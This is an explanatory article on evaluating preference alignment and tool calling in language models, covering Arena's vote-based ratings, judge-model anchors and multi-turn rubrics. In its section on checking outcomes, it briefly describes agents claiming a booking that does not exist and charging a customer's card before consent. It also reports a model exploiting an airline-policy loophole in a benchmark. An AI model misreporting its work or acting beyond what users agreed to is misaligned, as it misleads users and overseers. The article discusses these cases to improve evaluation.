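# Evaluating preference alignment and function calling in single-turn and multi-turn dialogue

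## What is measured, and what counts as a turn

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text. Many people use them to get answers, and companies also connect them to other software so that a model can look up an order or reserve a seat. Evaluators therefore want to know whether users like what a model writes and whether it sends other software the right instructions. The match between a model's behaviour and what people prefer is usually called preference alignment, and a model's use of other software is called function calling or tool calling.

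A tester can examine preference alignment or function calling on a single request or over a whole conversation. Suppose Ana wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo. She might ask one question about flights, or give one complete order for a ticket. She might discuss the trip over several messages. Or she might ask for a booking, leave out some of the details and change her mind partway through. Each case requires different evidence that the model served her well.

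### What people prefer

Suppose Ana, who is traveling with a small child, asks two models whether to take an early nonstop flight or a cheaper one with a stop in Frankfurt. One model sets out the advantages of each flight, and the other recommends the nonstop in two sentences. Fact-checking could catch an error such as an impossible connection time, but it can't determine which of two accurate replies is better. The natural way to judge them is to show both replies to a number of people and ask which one they would rather have received. The share of such comparisons that a model wins is its win rate.

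Preference alignment here means agreement with what people in general prefer, though the term can also mean agreement with what one particular user has asked for. If Ana has said that she never flies before nine and likes short answers, a long reply praising the 6:40 departure does not meet her preferences, even if many other readers like it. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) makes the same distinction between general methods, which learn from pooled preference data, and personalized methods, which learn from data about one user.

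Developers also train models on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers fit a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

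Preference data always reflects the particular people who supplied it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and hired 40 contractors to label the data. They noted that the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging annotators' preferences is a further problem. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model that learns from the average will be direct with everyone, which suits the 40% badly.

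Tests of preference share this weakness. A 60% win rate can result from every reader slightly preferring one model, or from three readers in five strongly preferring that model's style while the other two strongly dislike it. One user's stated wishes are easier to test because a tester can compare a reply with them directly. Checking a reply against "never before nine", for example, only requires comparing two clock times.

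### What a function call is

Now suppose Ana already knows what she wants: flight XY482 on 12 March 2027, in economy, with one checked bag. A model that only writes text cannot reserve the seat. Function calling, as Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) define it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, is a model's ability to invoke external functions or tools in response to what a user asks. The developer first describes each available function in a schema, which gives its name, its purpose, and the parameters it takes with their types. For a booking function the schema might contain this:

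```
name:          book_flight
description:   Reserve a seat on a specific flight
parameters:
  flight         string    required
  date           string    required   (year-month-day)
  passenger      string    required
  cabin          string    required   ("economy" or "business")
  checked_bags   integer   optional
```

The model receives the schema along with Ana's message. Instead of ordinary prose it then produces a structured request, the function call:

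```
{"name": "book_flight",
 "arguments": {"flight": "XY482", "date": "2027-03-12",
               "passenger": "Ana Reis", "cabin": "economy",
               "checked_bags": 1}}
```

In function calling, the model requests a function call and the application runs the code. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a loop of five steps: the application sends the model a request with a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the matching code, the application sends back the result, and the model either writes its final reply or makes further calls. In Ana's case, the result might be a short record with a reservation code and a price of 214 euros, which the model uses to tell her that she has a seat.

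To check this order, the tester writes down the correct call in advance (the reference), and a program compares the function name and each argument with it. BFCL, a widely used benchmark, scores many single calls in roughly this way. Fitting the schema is a weaker test than matching the reference. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls reliably conform to the schema, so the field for bags will contain a whole number, but it doesn't ensure that this is the number of bags Ana has.

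Sometimes a model should make no function call. If Ana asks for a hotel and the only available function books flights, the model should respond that it has no suitable function. Patil and colleagues include cases that test whether a model can abstain in this way. Other requests need several calls in one response, such as when Ana wants prices for three dates and the searches don't depend on each other.

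### Turns and steps

A turn is one user message together with everything the model does before the next user message. A step is one model output within a turn, such as a single function call. Suppose Ana asks a model to book the cheapest nonstop flight to Oslo on Friday. The model may search the timetable, look up the baggage rules, fetch her profile, check for free seats and make the reservation, one call after another, before it reports back. This task is multi-step because it takes five calls, but it is still single-turn, however many calls the model makes, because Ana sent only one message.

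*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to use tools, formalizes the distinction in nearly the same way. A dialogue is a sequence of turns, and each turn is a sequence of steps that starts with the user's query and ends with the model's final reply. The paper counts the query and the tools' responses as steps too, so its step totals are higher than a count of model outputs alone. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) also places the tool steps inside the turn, and calls a task multi-turn if it has at least two turns.

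In a single-turn test, the model gets one complete request and the tester scores its response, regardless of how many steps the response took. A multi-turn test has two or more user messages, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones or add to them. Two unrelated questions in the same chat would not qualify. A clarifying question from the model ends a turn because the user speaks next, so a single task can take several turns without the user asking for anything new.

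The literature does not use these words consistently. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) counts user messages, model replies and tool interactions all as turns. In *TopoCurate* (2026), a turn is one cycle of reasoning, action and observation, and does not involve the user. Ana's Friday booking, with one request and five calls, is one turn by the definition above. It would be five turns by *TopoCurate*'s definition, and seven or twelve by the message-counting method, depending on whether a call and its result count together or separately. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates multi-turn evaluation with a coding agent that receives one task and works through a loop of tool calls, which is a single turn by the definition above.

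Steps and turns make a task hard in different ways. A model working through many steps has to carry the output of one call into the next without losing or garbling it, while over many turns the user gives information in pieces and withdraws some of it. A high score on long chains of calls is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle a long conversation. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) make this point in *ToolTurns* about ToolBench, an earlier test that covers more than 16,000 software interfaces but gives the model only one user instruction per problem. They note that the later tool steps are not further user turns.

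### The same trip as a conversation

Ana's third way of using the model involves no booking. She asks about routes to Oslo, mentions the child and the rule about nine o'clock, spends two messages on where to stay, and then returns to flights to ask which one she should take. A tester could show readers two complete conversations and ask which assistant they would prefer, or could ask Ana herself at the end. A narrower check is whether the last recommendation still fits what she said about early departures several messages earlier.

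Comparing two models on such a conversation is awkward because, as Gholami and colleagues observe, an assistant's answer changes what the user says next. After the first reply, Ana's conversation with one model starts to differ from her conversation with the other. The tester can freeze the history and compare only the last reply, but then each model answers in a conversation it did not conduct. Or the tester can let both conversations run and ask people to judge two texts that may have quite different content. Both designs are reasonable, and they measure somewhat different things.

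The fourth case combines everything. Ana writes that she needs a flight to Oslo on Friday. Her request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the model needs to carry it out, in this case the departure city and the time of day. The model should ask for both. She answers, the model searches and offers two flights, and she picks one. Before the model books it, she writes that Saturday would be better and that she will have a bag. The model has to search again, drop the Friday plan, keep the parts of her request that still hold, and book.

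The airline's records after the conversation ends are better proof of success here than any single reference call. They should contain one reservation in Ana's name, for Saturday, with one bag, and no leftover reservation for Friday. Anthropic uses a similar example to distinguish a test's transcript from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. To run many such tests, researchers usually have another language model play Ana.

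### What a program can check

Measuring preference usually requires a person, or a judge model in a person's place, because nobody can write down in advance the best reply to Ana's question about the nonstop flight. Many replies would be acceptable, and a reader has to judge what makes one better than another, such as its tone or what it leaves out. A function call consists of a name and a few values, and the tester often knows what they should be, so code can compare them quickly and with the same result each time. Anthropic lists drawbacks for all three methods: code rejects valid answers that depart from the expected pattern, human graders are slow and expensive, and model graders vary from run to run and need calibration against people.

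The division is useful but imperfect, first because more than one set of calls can be correct. Ana's destination could appear as "Oslo" or as the airport code OSL, and the date in several formats. The model could check seats before or after baggage rules. Patil and colleagues cite the difficulty of deciding when a call is valid as one of two reasons the field had no standard benchmark before theirs. To handle variation in wording, *UniToolCall* (2026) standardizes the calls and looks for an exact match, then accepts a semantic match if its score reaches 0.7. This allows "OSL", but a similarity threshold could also accept an argument that is close but wrong. *AuditKIT* (2026) lets the tester list several valid sequences of calls in the reference and choose how strictly to compare arguments, with the loosest setting checking only the function name.

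*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test with retail and airline customer service tasks, avoids most of this by scoring the outcome rather than the agent's steps. The agent may look things up in any order, as long as the final database matches the expected one and the replies contain the information the customer needed. This makes the tasks harder to write, because if the instructions leave the payment method open, for example, two correct conversations can end in different databases. The designers therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote each task until they believed only one outcome was possible.

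Even then, a model can find an outcome the designers missed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the successor test, τ²-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected solution did. The airline might have objected, but the case shows that a failing score from a program can be due to gaps in the reference solution as much as to the model's performance.

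A program can also pass work that a customer would complain about. For example, the model may make the right reservation but charge Ana's card before she has agreed to the price. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their check can miss this kind of violation. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* that an agent may complete every task correctly and still fail overall if its replies are confusing or inappropriate. Gholami and colleagues score task success and dialogue quality separately for this reason, and find that models can rank very differently on the two. Zhang and colleagues break the intended behaviour in each turn into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the final reply offered at least one cheaper alternative, and have a judge model answer them. These questions are narrower than "was this a good reply?", but unlike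 a program's check, the answers still depend on a model's reading of the text.

The opposite error, treating preference votes as good evidence about facts the voters cannot see, is at least as serious. A warm, clear message telling Ana that her seat is confirmed would please most readers, but if they see only the conversation, they cannot know that the database is empty.

Researchers therefore gather several kinds of evidence. To measure preference, they collect human votes, use judge models, and build sets of labelled response pairs to test those judges. They also test whether a model follows an individual user's stated preferences. To evaluate function calling, they compare single calls with reference calls and check the final state of simulated services. Tests of tool use in conversation involve simulated users or, less often, real people. Researchers also run controlled experiments that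 present the same task in one turn and over several turns, and they study records of actual use.

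## Human votes between two answers

The best-known test of preference is Arena, a public website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original site, which opened in April 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard, which ranks models for everyday chat, listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

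### How a vote works

Ana could take her question about the nonstop flight to Arena, where visitors write their own prompts. Two models, labelled A and B, answer side by side. She votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. If she is undecided, she can keep chatting with both before she votes. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count, and neither do votes in a separate mode where visitors choose two named models to compare.

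Chiang and colleagues asked visitors to compare two answers instead of scoring each one because it is hard to get so many strangers to use a scale the same way. One visitor's seven out of ten may be another's nine, but both can say which answer they prefer.

Arena cleans its data before computing a ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it removes conversations in which a visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes) and cuts back very common prompts (around 10%). Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from visitors whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

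### From votes to ratings

A model's plain win rate depends on which opponents it happened to meet. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, deals with this by giving every model one score and estimating all the scores together. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

```
P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))
```

A model's chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between the two models' scores. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance, and adding the same number to every score leaves the chances unchanged. Ratings therefore rank models against one another but don't show whether any of them is good.

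The scores come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the calculation in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each vote becomes a row of numbers with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model, and the outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. A program searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. With only two models, the difference in scores can be calculated by hand. If A wins 64 votes out of 100, the best-fitting difference is ln(64/36), or about 0.575. With many models, the fit also uses indirect evidence. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, A's score will be higher than B's even if no vote compared A and B directly.

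Arena converts the scores to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. One unit of score is then worth 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so the difference of 0.575 becomes 100 points. Arena also adds a constant to all the ratings to keep a chosen reference model at a fixed value. To get back from a rating gap to a win rate, one computes

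```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))
```

A gap of 100 points means odds of 10^0.25, or 1.78 to 1, which is a 64% win rate. A gap of 30 points means odds of 10^0.075, or 1.19 to 1, which is about 54%.

| Rating gap | Predicted win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 30 | 54.3% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, so the leader should win about 51 of every 100 comparisons with the runner-up. The tenth-place model had 1,501 points and should still win about 46 of 100 against the leader.

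The formula does not account for ties. Arena handles them by entering each decided vote as two matches with the same winner, and each tie as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). A tie therefore pulls the two scores together. Other versions of the model give ties a separate probability. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested two classic versions on Arena's data and found errors above 10% in the predicted ties, because these versions use a single setting for all pairs even though some pairs tie more often than others. Letting the setting vary by pair cut the error about a hundredfold.

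Each rating also has a confidence interval, a range that reflects how much the estimate could vary by chance. Chiang and colleagues set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking code, includes a small example based on data released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an interval entirely above all the others. The next five models' ratings spanned 23 points, but their intervals overlapped so much that all five would share second place under this rule.

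### Length and formatting

Voters may favour an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. Li and colleagues deal with this through style control, which adds terms for style to the regression:

```
log-odds that A wins = a − b + (length weight × length difference)
                             + (similar terms for headings, bold text and lists)
```

The regression's length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore counts for more between short answers. It gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the style weights and the models' scores from the same votes. If long answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the length weight accounts for that advantage and the models' scores no longer include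 it.

When Li and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered far more than any formatting feature. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

Style control can also remove too much. An answer that explains its reasoning is often longer and better, and the regression may attribute a win to length when it was due to the explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that randomized trials would be needed to settle it. The choice of rating also depends on what one wants to measure. Someone who finds headings easier to read really prefers the answer that has them, so the uncorrected rating is closer to what visitors liked. The corrected rating estimates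 what they would have liked if both answers had looked alike.

### Votes in longer conversations

Arena has allowed conversations of several turns from the start, but the 243,329 early conversations that Chiang and colleagues counted averaged only 1.3 turns. Since every conversation has at least one turn, at most about three in ten went further, so the early ratings were mostly based on first answers.

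Votes cast after several turns are harder to interpret. Ana casts one vote for the whole exchange, and we can't tell from it whether she based her choice on the first reply or the fourth. Her follow-up message may also suit one model's previous answer better than the other's. Because the site suggests continuing when a visitor can't choose, longer conversations probably contain a higher share of pairs that looked equal at first.

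In 2026 Arena began collecting comparisons during conversations already under way. In the site's direct mode, a visitor normally chats with one chosen model and does not vote. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, a feature it calls Battles in Direct. According to Arena's help page from February 2026, a battle occasionally appears during the chat, and the visitor votes and then returns to the direct conversation. Arena has counted these votes in its leaderboards since 12 May 2026.

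Suppose Ana has spent five messages discussing routes, hotels and her rule about departures before nine o'clock with one model, and now asks which flight to take. Two models each answer using that same conversation history, and a good answer may depend on remembering her rule. The vote measures how well each model continues the conversation from that point, not how well it would have handled the first five messages.

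The new votes also change what the leaderboard measures. Arena reports that these battles have longer queries, harder prompts, and more coding and instruction following. It discards battles where the visitor skips the vote, so every vote it keeps from this source is a clear choice between A and B.

Arena found two biases in these votes. Visitors favoured model A, the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model in the earlier turns. Arena corrected for both in the way it corrects for style, by adding terms to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Leaving the style terms aside, the calculation becomes roughly

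```
log-odds that A wins = a − b + (left-side advantage, in direct-chat battles)
                             + (same-developer advantage, for whichever
                                model shares a developer with the earlier turns)
```

Suppose, for illustration, that the same-developer advantage is 20 points. Ana has been talking to a Claude model, and the battle is between a different Claude model and an equally strong Gemini model. The Claude model in the battle will win about 53% of such votes. The fit attributes the extra three percentage points to the same-developer term and leaves the two models' ratings equal.

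The position term is easy to defend because the side of the screen has nothing to do with quality. The developer term is more debatable. The advantage could come from an answer matching the tone of the earlier turns, which is weak evidence about the model in general. It could also come from people who chose that developer's model because they like how its models write, in which case the correction removes some real preference along with the bias. The announcement doesn't report the size of either effect, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

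### Private testing and unequal sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. The paper states that several of them work at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. They examined records of two million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

Singh and colleagues' main complaint is that Arena lets developers test versions anonymously before release and publishes a score only for the version they release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. If a developer tests many versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good, because it is the largest of several noisy estimates.

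In a test of this on the real site, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but the objection still stands because a developer gains by picking the higher of two noisy scores. LMArena's stronger point is about the votes that come in after release. By its own analysis, the inflation is about 11 points (a win rate of 51.6%) after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks towards zero as new votes are added.

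Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in its summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in its main text. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the inflation on the actual leaderboard.

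The other part of the advantage remains even with fresh votes, because a developer with 27 versions to choose from can find the one that Arena's visitors really do like best. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely the tastes of Arena's visitors match those of other users. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, also objected that Arena's first public reply did not address the scores that developers do not have to publish. Those scores would show how reliably a company builds models that people like.

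LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. Since September 2025 it has marked an anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. This deals with the noise, but the discarded versions' scores remain unpublished.

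Singh and colleagues also found that Arena shows some models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a much smaller developer, exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Showing some models more often than others does not necessarily distort the ratings. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, a model with few votes would only have a wider uncertainty interval, and Arena gives less weight to kinds of battles that appear very often. Unequal access to data is a stronger concern, because developers who run their own models for Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose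 trained parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined.

In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses a judge model instead of human voters. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but it does not measure the gain in human votes.

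### Narrow leads and similar models

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could remove to change the top-ranked model. Checking every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to one model's lead over another and removed the most influential ones. They then refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to replace the top model on Chatbot Arena. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, obtained a similar result on a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, where removing five votes or reversing three changed the leader.

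These are worst cases, and they don't show that Arena's rankings are mostly chance. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random, the overall order hardly moved. Under a stricter criterion, the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than the uncertainty in both ratings, which took about 13 times as many vote changes on average. Models with nearly equal ratings are best treated as tied.

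More votes do not always separate closely matched models. In November 2026, Arena's ranking for software and IT questions was based on more than three million votes, but its top two models were one point apart. Dishonest votes can also distort rankings. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that manipulation could raise a model's rank by as many as 45 places.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one score per model is enough to predict the odds between any two models. If A beats B with odds of 1.78 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, then A must beat C with odds of 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.16 to 1 (a 76% win rate). Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of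 their 7,797 decided battles, but their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

This is probably because readers compare similar answers on the few details that differ. If two replies to Ana's question are almost the same and only one mentions that the connection in Frankfurt is tight, most readers will choose that one. If one reply is a table and the other a friendly paragraph, the choice depends more on taste, and the votes split more evenly.

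Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect with a multiplier k, so that the log-odds become k(a − b). They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. These estimates exclude ties, which are more common between related models. With ties counted as half wins, as Arena counts them, the three estimates fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, but with less certainty.

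Correcting for this barely changes the overall leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The largest move was eight points. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one, because the two versions' ratings will usually make them look more evenly matched than they are. Bakshi and colleagues recommend direct votes between the two versions. In their simulations, about 260 of these votes reduced the typical error to three percentage points, and more votes would reduce it further. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, however many they added.

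### What voters can judge

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by having graduate students rejudge a sample of battles. The students did not know which models had written the answers, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair, looking up facts with a search engine. Arena's visitors agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with one another in 79% of cases for one pair of models and 90% for another. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

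Votes therefore give some information about correctness, but voters miss errors that a few minutes of checking would find. The sample also compared GPT-4 Turbo with two clearly weaker models. Today's leading models are much closer in quality and their mistakes may be harder to see, so we can't assume the same level of agreement.

The ratings also depend on what visitors choose to ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a judge model in place of voters. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 58.3% on travel itineraries and 53.3% on film recommendations. Travellers' questions would therefore have put the two models much closer together than programmers' questions. About a third of the votes on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 were in the software and IT category, and Chiang and colleagues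 expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. A high rating is good evidence that these people liked a model's answers to their own questions, but weaker evidence for a travel agency choosing a model for its customers.

Visitors also vote before they have acted on the answer. Ana may vote for the reply that recommends the connection through Frankfurt and miss her second flight a week later, but her vote will still count for that model. She also cannot tell from a chat window whether a model made a correct function call, so Arena's newer rankings of agents, Agent Arena and the Alignment Index, use records of what the agents did.

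## Answers compared by a judge model

Collecting enough human votes to rate a new model takes time, so developers often have another language model compare the answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues popularized the practice in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. They reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. They also found that judge models tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers.

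A tester can show the judge two answers and ask which is better, or show it one answer and ask how well it meets a list of written criteria (a rubric). Comparing two answers is closer to an Arena vote. A rubric is more useful when the tester can say in advance what a good answer must contain.

### Comparison with a fixed opponent

Comparing every model with every other one gets expensive. With 22 models and 750 prompts, there are 231 pairs of models and 173,250 comparisons. Many pairwise tests therefore pick one model as a fixed opponent, the anchor, and compare all the others only with it. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, set out the procedure:

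1. All the models answer the same prompts. One prompt might be Ana's question about the nonstop flight.
2. For each prompt, the judge reads the anchor's answer and one other model's answer. It gives one of five verdicts, from a clear loss for the other model (−2) through a tie (0) to a clear win (2).
3. The tester counts each win as 1, each tie as 0.5 and each loss as 0, and takes the average. A model with 400 wins, 100 ties and 250 losses has a win rate of 60%.
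4. The tester ranks the models by their win rates against the anchor, or fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the same verdicts.

This takes about 16,500 comparisons instead of 173,250.

The best-known tests of this kind are AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions from several older collections, and its raw win rates favored models that wrote longer answers. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled win rate, which removes this advantage with a regression much like Arena's style control, plus a term for the difficulty of each prompt. After fitting the weights, the tester sets the length difference to zero and calculates how often the model would have won. If a model beats the anchor 60% of the time and its longer answers contribute 0.2 to the log-odds, its length-controlled win rate is about 55%.

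Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena's visitors. Version 2.0 has 500 difficult questions, mostly on software, mathematics and logic, and 250 creative writing requests. Any test with a fixed anchor becomes worse at distinguishing between models as they improve, because once nearly every new model beats the anchor on most prompts, their win rates bunch together near 100%.

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional rating without using a fixed set of prompts or a fixed anchor. AutoEval samples recent prompts from the site, each with an answer that another model gave there, and has the new model answer the same prompts. A reward model then estimates the probability that each answer would win a vote. Arena combines these estimates with real votes for the other models to calculate the rating.

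### How the anchor changes the ranking

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of the 22 models in turn as the anchor on Arena-Hard 2.0, with five different judges. They compared the resulting rankings with Arena's human ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

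With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, τ ranged from 0.32 with the worst anchor, o3, to 0.58 with the best, Qwen3 32B. The judge's ranking therefore put 66% of pairs in the same order as Arena's voters with o3 as the anchor, and 79% with Qwen3 32B. The paper also reports a narrower range for the same judge, 0.37 to 0.56, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The worst anchor, o3, was the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If o3's reply to Ana is better than the replies of both model A and model B, the judge records two losses, and the tester learns nothing about whether A or B is better. On average, two models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% for the mid-ranked o3 Mini. Very weak anchors also tell models apart poorly, because almost every model beats them.

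This makes it hard to tell which of two similar models is better. To detect that one model is better on 55% of the prompts that separate the two, a tester needs about 617 such prompts. The full test would then need roughly 1,010 prompts with o3 Mini as the anchor, or 1,370 with o3, but Arena-Hard 2.0 has only 750. A difference of a few points between two models' win rates on this test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

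Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. For a given judge, the gap in τ between the best and worst anchors was 0.18 to 0.31, while the gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18 when each judge compared all pairs. This somewhat overstates the anchor's importance, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

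Even without an anchor, the best judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at only τ = 0.51. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the prompts rather than the judge, because Arena-Hard has a larger share of technical problems than the prompts Arena's visitors write.

The practical advice is to use an anchor of middling strength relative to the models under test, and to report how often comparisons against it distinguish them. With three models or fewer, comparing all pairs requires no more comparisons than using an outside anchor.

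### Scores against a rubric

Under the simplest rubric, the judge model gives a single mark. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now score above nine out of ten on MT-Bench, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Newer multi-turn tests use longer conversations and more specific criteria.

MultiChallenge, which Deshpande and colleagues published in 2025, gives the judge criteria written for each individual conversation. Its conversations pose four kinds of challenge:

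- Instruction retention: the model must keep following an instruction from early in the conversation, such as Ana's request for short answers.
- Inference memory: the model must use a detail the user mentioned earlier without being reminded of it, such as the fact that Ana is traveling with a child.
- Versioned editing: the model must revise a text over several rounds and keep track of which version the user means.
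- Self-coherence: the model must stay consistent with what it said before, even if the user pushes back.

In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 41.4%. The models tested date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

Hy-MultiTurn is longer and more detailed, with 209 conversations of 12 to 76 turns each. Ye and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, identified six recurring causes of failure in a large Chinese chatbot's conversations, then wrote new conversations around each cause.

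| What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Remember a passing remark | The user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for flowers. Lilies are toxic to cats. |
| Follow many accumulated rules | A recipe must still have ten rows after the user adds sesame oil. |
| Use the latest values | A price goes from 99 up to 129 and back to 99, and the annual price depends on it. |
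| Pick out the right objects | The user wants notes only for office plants of certain types in certain places. |
| Hold back from acting | The user presses for a plan to quarantine a drug batch, but none of the formal conditions has been met. |
| Resolve a distant reference | "It" means a rule from more than 20 turns ago, not the ticket under discussion. |

The designers fixed the correct answers and the scoring criteria before they inserted irrelevant turns, and checked that the additions didn't change the answer. There are 6,317 criteria in total, between 3 and 176 per task. A program checks the accumulated rules. For the other five kinds of task, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro each decide whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the average over the three judges. Each response gets two scores:

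```
partial credit  = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria
strict accuracy = 1 if the response meets every criterion, otherwise 0
```

A response that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria gets a partial-credit score of 90% and a strict score of zero. Some errors bring both scores to zero; for example, a model that recommends lilies to the cat owner gets no credit for its good advice on watering.

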